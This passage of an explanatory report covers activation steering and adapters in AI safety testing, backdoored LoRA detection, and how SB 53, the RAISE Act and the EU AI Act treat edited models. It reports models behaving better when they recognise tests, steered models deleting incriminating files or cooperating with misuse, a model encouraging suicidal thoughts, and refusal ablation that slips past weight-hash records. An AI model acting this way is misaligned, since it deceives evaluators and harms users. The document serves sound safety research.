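The projection needs no extra training or data, but it does require the weights from before safety training, which developers don't always publish. It may also remove part of what the adapter was meant to learn.

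## Steering as a tool for testing and protecting models

Developers also use steering to make models safer. They can check a safety test by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether it behaves worse. They can also keep a model close to its intended character by steering it during training or limiting its activations after deployment. Both uses could fail if models detect steering or recover from it, and experiments show that some models can do both to a limited extent.

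### Steering against test awareness

Some models remark during a safety test that the scenario looks artificial. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because the model might behave worse when nothing suggests a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its answers isn't enough to rule out evaluation awareness.

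Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report that the company published with the model in 2025, describes how to investigate this with steering:

1. Write two sentences that differ in whether the model is in a test. In one pair, an AI is either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" or simply talking to a user.
2. Make a steering vector that points towards "test" from the difference between the sentences' last-token activations.
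3. Run the safety tests while subtracting the vector at every token.
4. Repeat the tests with control vectors that have nothing to do with testing.
5. Compare how often the model misbehaves without steering, with the test vector and with the controls.

Anthropic tried 14 steering directions, of which four came from pairs of sentences and ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The researchers chose steering strengths that had a clear effect without making much of the output incoherent, and excluded the transcripts that were still garbled.

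The table gives results for three sets of scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The last column shows results for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9% | about 11% |
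| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

On the honeypots, every direction made the model mention tests less often, but its behaviour did not reliably get worse. Most directions either raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1 and 5% or did not raise it.

In one honeypot test, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The unsteered model had refused without mentioning a test, so unspoken recognition of the test may have influenced its refusal. Anthropic also considers the more mundane explanation that the vector impaired the steered model's reasoning.

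Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that steered Sonnet 4.5 still behaved better than unsteered Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 may also recognise some tests, so a fairer comparison would steer both models. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains part of the improvement during training, and that the model's behaviour also improved independently of it.

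Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but the direction might not affect the model when it runs unsteered. Anthropic therefore sampled 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the strength of the four main features predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly.

### Why the comparison needs control vectors

Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with long random vectors can weaken a model's refusals, so worse behaviour under steering doesn't by itself show that a change in test awareness was the cause. Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 with ten random sparse-autoencoder features at the same length as the chosen features. The random features produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots and reduced the model's mentions of tests less than the chosen features did.

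This is useful evidence, but ten controls are not many. If a quarter of all random features could cause misaligned actions, ten random picks would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The controls matched the features in length, but the vectors made from pairs of sentences kept their own lengths, so the comparison provides weaker evidence about those vectors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses better-matched controls, made from pairs of sentences on neutral subjects, such as a train arriving at a station or leaving it. The researchers steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was about the highest strength they could use before the model's output became strange.

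Steering with the vector from the pair contrasting a test with a conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in audits where another model probed Opus 4.6 over many turns. The increase was mainly in cooperation with misuse by users and with harmful system prompts. The other test vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Misaligned actions stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

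The choice of sentences may explain part of this result. Subtracting the vector for "test" minus "conversation with a user" also pushes the model towards conversation with a user, which could make it more obliging regardless of how it represents tests. Anthropic also tried a second vector, averaged over many prompts about testing and deployment, from work by Hua and colleagues (2025) on the same kind of steering. This vector had little effect on behaviour, but it also reduced mentions of tests much less than the first, so it doesn't show whether the choice of sentences mattered.

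The researchers also checked for sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Steering against test awareness or refusal did not significantly change Opus 4.6's scores on two sets of biology questions. If the model had been scoring low because it recognised a test, steering should have raised its scores.

Later models show a similar pattern. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, though this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

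Researchers outside Anthropic have found larger differences between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes finding a linear direction for test awareness in several open reasoning models and steering them towards and away from it. Test awareness significantly affected how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models, so reassuring results on Claude can't replace tests of other models.

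### Does a steered model show what would happen in service?

Steering may not remove all of a model's awareness that a test scenario is artificial. To check this, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, on 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's answers in the blackmail scenario. Steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of a test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of answers. If the remaining awareness makes the model behave better, the steered test will underestimate how badly it might behave when deployed.

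Steering can also make a model look less safe in a test than it is in normal use. The vector may damage the model's judgement, or weaken refusals as a side effect. Anthropic also raises the possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by checking whether a situation is a test. A suspicious request from a real user might then trigger the same caution, so steering would remove a protection the model normally has.

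These errors can raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower than the rate under steering. If steering causes a large increase in misbehaviour that control vectors don't reproduce, that is a good reason to distrust the original test. A small increase is weaker evidence that the test is sound, especially if the model still shows signs of knowing it is being tested. Anthropic concluded from its Sonnet 4.5 experiments that developers need more realistic tests.

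### Persona vectors and steering during training

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. An automated procedure turns a plain-language description of the trait into the two groups of activations needed for a mean-difference vector. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises it.

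Developers can monitor a model for the trait by measuring the projection of its activations onto this vector. If fine-tuning has introduced the trait, they can suppress it by subtracting the vector during inference, though strong steering usually makes the model less useful.

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose a model's projection on the sycophancy direction starts at 2, but the training examples contain so much flattery that the model fits them best at 5.

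- In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they supply the missing 3. The change remains after training, so the model has become more sycophantic.
- In preventative steering, a hook supplies the 3 from the start. The projection is already 5, so the training data gives the weights no reason to raise it. When the developers remove the hook, the projection returns to 2.

The model can still learn other things from the examples. Soligo and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment suggests that this might help because, if the hook has already strengthened a general harmful tendency, strengthening it in the weights too would do little to lower the training loss.

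The method requires developers to know which trait to guard against. Training might also change the model along another direction that has the same effect, as happened in Cai and colleagues' experiments. The weights are also trained with shifted activations that they won't receive in use, which could weaken the skills that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Developers therefore need to test both the trait and the new skills after removing the hook.

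### A lower limit on the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for one direction that represents a chat model's normal character, rather than a separate direction for each trait. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a jester, a ghost and a consultant, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They also recorded the models answering as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation for these normal answers minus the mean for the role-played answers.

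Models moved along this axis even when no one tried to manipulate them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to their normal position while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

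Lu and colleagues prevent this with activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum, τ, for the projection on the axis:

h' = h + max(0, τ − h·u)u

Here u is the axis, scaled to length 1. This is the earlier formula for setting a projection to a chosen value τ, applied only to tokens whose projection is below τ. With τ = 4, a projection of 2 rises to 4, while a projection of 7 doesn't change.

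Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that told them to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few of these scores.

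Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful answers to roughly 26 to 35% of the prompts. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same jailbreaks and ability tests, so the trade-off may be worse on new ones.

The tests of ability don't measure whether capping makes models worse at fiction or role-play. It might, because requests to write in a particular voice also moved models away from the Assistant. Capping also restricts personas according to their distance from the Assistant, not how harmful they are. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from it, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

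The right threshold is also hard to transfer to other settings. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of their recorded projections, and report that this is close to the average for normal Assistant answers. That is puzzling, because most of the recordings were of role-play and normal Assistant answers should be near the high end of the axis. They may have counted percentiles from the other end, so anyone repeating the method should check τ against the model's normal answers. If τ is close to the average for those answers, capping alters many of them as well as unusual ones.

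*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. If the model's normal position in a language is below the English threshold, capping will alter its ordinary answers. If its normal position is far above the threshold, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect. An operator would need to set the threshold τ separately for each language.

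### Can models tell that someone is steering them?

A test that relies on steering could mislead if the model detects the steering and behaves differently because of it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could report such steering. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and then added a vector for one of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection before mentioning the word, and identified the word correctly.

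Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials with no vector. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards yes. However, some versions of the models with less safety training gave many false alarms.

Whether a model reported an injected vector depended heavily on the conditions. Weak vectors often went unreported, while strong ones dominated the answer or made it incoherent. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 in 100. When asked simply whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model suggested in only 2 of 50 answers that it had detected the injected concept. That figure is probably the most relevant to safety tests, which normally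 give no warning about steering. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Researchers dispute whether such reports reflect a model's access to its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell steered trials from normal ones more often than chance. A harder version added a third possibility, that someone had altered the prompt instead of the activations. A model that detects only that something is odd could pass the first test but couldn't tell these two changes apart. The paper concludes that there is no evidence that the models' reports specifically track changes to their activations.

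*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that open models can detect that something is wrong but often make up what it is. Even this limited ability could matter for safety testing, because a model only has to tell steered runs from normal ones to behave differently in the steered ones.

### Training a model to detect steering

Training greatly improves detection. In *Steering Awareness*, researchers trained seven adapters on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. One was the adapter described in the previous section, which weakened refusals. The researchers also tested whether five of the trained models could resist vectors pushing them towards a wrong answer to a factual question. The table gives percentages before and after training.

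| Model | Steering detected: before | After | Concept named: after | Steered into wrong answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8 | 96 | 71 | 21 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 91 | 78 | 14 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 86 | 71 | 24 | 29 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0 | 50 | 39 | 33 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 43 | 29 | 33 | 43 |

In this comparison, none of the trained models reported an injection on an unsteered prompt, but Gemma reported one for 6% of random vectors.

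The trained models mainly recognised vectors like those in their training. Gemma detected 89 to 96% of vectors from several methods whose directions were close to the mean difference, but only 1% of those from PCA. A developer could therefore often avoid detection by making the vector differently.

Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. All five were easier to steer into a chosen wrong answer after training, partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training also appears to link the injected vector to a report of steering without cancelling the vector's effect on the rest of the answer.

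An adapter that enables a model to detect steering can also weaken its other abilities. Gemma's score fell from 74% to 51% on MMLU and from 83% to 13% on GSM8K. Running the adapter at 90% of its strength kept detection just as high and raised these scores to 58% and 33%, still far below the original model's. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

### Recovering from steering in the middle of an answer

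Models sometimes recover from steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated one. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. With the steering vector still active, it then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

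Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its answers in this way and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Recovery was most common under moderate steering, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive.

Much of this self-correction is a response to the off-topic text rather than a detection of the steering vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model an answer that had already gone off topic, it tried to correct itself 7 to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts. Given the same openings, the steered model tried only 2 to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of its attempts. Steering therefore seems to hinder self-correction, even though it causes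 the errors that prompt the model to correct itself.

After a steered model restarts its answer, something besides the on-topic text it has already written helps it stay on topic. Its corrected answers improved about twice as much as answers that continued from an on-topic opening of the same length under the same steering. Setting 26 sparse-autoencoder features to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not reduce restarts. These 26 features therefore contribute to recovery but don't account for most of it.

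Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. This might help a model withstand an attacker who steers it, but it could also undo steering that an operator added for safety, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't tell the two apart. Without the instruction, recovery is too rare to interfere much with either kind of steering, although the experiment would have missed any recoveries the model didn't announce.

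## Which tests, records and legal duties apply to an edited model

A safety test result applies to the configuration tested, which includes the base weights and any adapter, steering vector, strength, choice of layers and condition for applying them. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold. Testing both ends of a range of strengths doesn't show how the model behaves at strengths in between. When Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B, it gave the most harmful answers at an intermediate strength.

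The number of configurations to test grows quickly. Suppose a service offers ten adapters and four steering vectors, each vector at three strengths, and allows at most one adapter and one vector at a time. That gives 11 × 13 = 143 configurations, counting the options of no adapter and no vector. Blocking untested combinations may take less work than testing all 143. With conditional steering, testers also need prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't.

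### What a record should contain

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file changes. It is a good way to check that a weights file is the one the testers used, but it does not cover code that runs alongside the weights.

Suppose a developer tests a model, records the hash of its weights, and then attaches a hook that ablates the refusal direction. The hash still matches, but the model now answers requests that it refused in the test. An unmerged adapter also changes the model's behaviour without changing the hash. Writing the same ablation into the weights produces the same behaviour as the hook but changes the hash. Saving the weights in a slightly different number format also changes the hash, with little effect on behaviour.

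A sufficient record would let someone else rebuild the tested model. The table lists what that takes.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Base model | Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template; number format |
| Adapter | Hash of the file; scaling factor; adapted matrices; merged or unmerged; tokens on which it is active |
| Steering | Hash of the vector; strength; layers; token positions; whether the hook adds, ablates or sets a limit |
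| Condition | Condition vector or probe; layer; threshold; direction of the comparison |
| Serving | Software version; hash of the hook code; system prompt; sampling settings; treatment of the KV cache when an edit is switched |

A hash of this whole record gives the configuration a single identifier, which the server can store with each answer. Changing the strength from 1 to 2 changes the identifier. For conditional steering, the server also needs to log whether the condition held for each request.

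The record could still be wrong, for instance if a bug stops the hook from running. An operator can check it by running a fixed set of prompts and comparing the logits with those saved during the safety test. A missing or extra hook will usually change the logits, although a conditional hook will do so only if one of the prompts triggers it.

### When developers have to assess a model again

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, a company that develops such models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and how it determines when a changed model counts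 as "substantially modified" and needs a new transparency report.

A developer must publish this report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. The report doesn't have to list active adapters or steering vectors.

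SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so whether adding an adapter or steering vector requires a new assessment depends largely on each company's own framework. A framework that required new tests only when a model became more capable would not cover an edit that weakened refusals but left the model's abilities unchanged.

It is also unclear how some of SB 53's definitions apply to steering. The law defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts. An adapter's matrices fit that definition, but a mean-difference vector arguably does not, because it comes from subtracting recorded activations. Developers must report unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to injury or death, among other incidents. An intruder who installed a steering hook might not have modified any weights as the law defines them, although another part of the definition of a reportable incident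 could still cover the resulting harm.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar and also makes large developers explain how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. A company that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

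### How the two states count fine-tuning

Both laws count the computation used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." by the developer. If a company spends 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 3 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. A small adapter would push a model over the threshold only if the model were already very close to it.

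The laws are less clear about an outside company that adapts someone else's frontier model. Both define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the natural reading, a company that trains only a small adapter is not a frontier developer, because it has not used 10²⁶ operations itself. But the count for the model includes the original training run, so the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

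Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered some cheaper models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. The amendments removed that provision, along with a requirement that the computing for a frontier model cost more than $100 million.

### The European Union's one-third rule

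Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties, based on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

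The European Commission uses compute as an indicator of whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Its *General FAQ* confirms that this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

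An example model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, shows how far a typical adapter falls below the threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work backwards through it. The adapter is trained on 100 million tokens. The steering vector comes from activations recorded on 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, which requires only the forward run.

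| Computation | Operations | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1/3 |
| Adapter | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/150,000 |
| Contrastive steering vector | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1/450,000,000 |

The figure for the adapter is slightly too high, because LoRA skips most of the gradient calculations for the frozen weights. Even at that figure, the developer would have to train on 50,000 times as much data, or 5 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold. Making the vector involves no training, so its training compute is arguably zero.

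Some modifications exceed the EU threshold of one-third of the base model's compute. In March 2026, Cursor confirmed that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If that is right, Cursor's own training used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the threshold.

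When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage, regardless of how much compute the provider used. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, continue to assess that risk.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and that enforcement has included fines since 2 August 2026.

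### Changes to high-risk systems

The one-third rule applies to models, but the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems built on them, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act defines a "substantial modification" to such a system as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose (quoted in Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*).

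This definition contains no compute threshold. Once the high-risk rules apply, a recruitment company that adds a steering vector to make its model stricter with applicants could be making a substantial modification, even though the vector needed no training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a new use can also bring new duties, for example when an operator moves a system designed for a low-risk purpose into a high-risk area.

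A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning for changes in advance, for example by testing three particular adapters and including them in the initial assessment. Approving a whole class of changes is harder. To safely approve every adapter trained on fewer than a million tokens, the provider would need an upper limit on how much such training can change behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that provides such a limit, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

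### Is compute a good measure of change?

A compute threshold is simple, and developers can usually tell before training whether a model will exceed it. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions in SB 53, the law requires it to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. A high threshold also spares small companies, since without one, anyone who trained an adapter to change a chatbot's tone might have to do the same paperwork as a model provider.

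Compute is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a model's behaviour. Soligo and colleagues used just nine rank-1 adapters to make a model broadly misaligned, and ablating the refusal direction requires no training. A company could use a great deal of compute to teach a model Icelandic without making it more dangerous.

The alternative is to measure the change in behaviour directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to do this, by comparing overall scores on different abilities or by comparing answers to individual questions. The two methods can give different results. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right both before and after an edit, but the 20 it gets wrong are entirely different, the edit has changed whether it is right on 40 questions without changing its score.

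Directly measuring how much an edit changes a model's behaviour requires extensive testing, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how large a change counts as a new model. They suggest studying how well simpler measures, such as the amount of compute or data, predict the change in behaviour. Compute seems a reasonable basis for deciding who must write a provider's documentation, but a bad one for deciding which edits need a safety test, since some of the edits that need the least compute are designed to remove refusals.

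### Adapters from public repositories

Many people use adapters that strangers have uploaded to public repositories such as the Hugging Face Hub. The file contains the matrices A and B but not the training data, and its description may be wrong. A careful user would want to know who made the adapter, what data they trained it on, and which version of which base model it was made for. They would also keep a hash of the file they tested, which can show whether the file has changed since then but not whether it was safe when tested.

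An adapter might contain a backdoor, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a behavioural test that runs the adapter on probe prompts, but the test depends on choosing probes with tokens similar to those in the unknown trigger.

Inspecting the matrices avoids this problem because it doesn't involve running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look at the adapter's changes to the four attention matrices in one layer. For each matrix, they compute the singular values, which measure the strengths of the separate pieces that make up BA, and summarise the change with five statistics, including the largest singular value's share of the total. This share is 0.8 for values of 8, 1 and 1, but 0.4 for values of 4, 3 and 3. The idea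 is that a backdoor links a trigger to a response in a simple way, so a few strong pieces dominate the change.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters per family. They tested each detector on 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. All three detectors classified every adapter correctly.

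Even with 50 correct verdicts out of 50, the detector's true error rate could be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. In a repository with 10,000 harmless adapters, that could mean nearly 600 false alarms. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the backdoored adapters used the same two types of trigger as the training set and the harmless ones came from datasets the detector had already seen. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector, but an attacker who knew the method might spread the change over more directions or put it in other layers.

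The two studies' results also differ on which measurements reveal a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, simple measures of the size of BA perfectly separated backdoored from harmless adapters in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that overall size was the weakest of the five statistics in every family. The first study measured every layer and the second only one, which may explain the difference. Each detector may also have partly learned how its own researchers trained their backdoored adapters, in which case it would do worse on adapters made by someone else.

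Harmless training on a narrow task can produce an adapter whose changes lie mostly in one direction, so a detector might flag an adapter that only makes a model answer in German. A backdoor detector may also miss an adapter that weakens refusals on every prompt, because such an adapter has no trigger. Someone who downloads an adapter therefore still has to run safety tests on the combination of model and adapter they intend to use, even if the file passes inspection.
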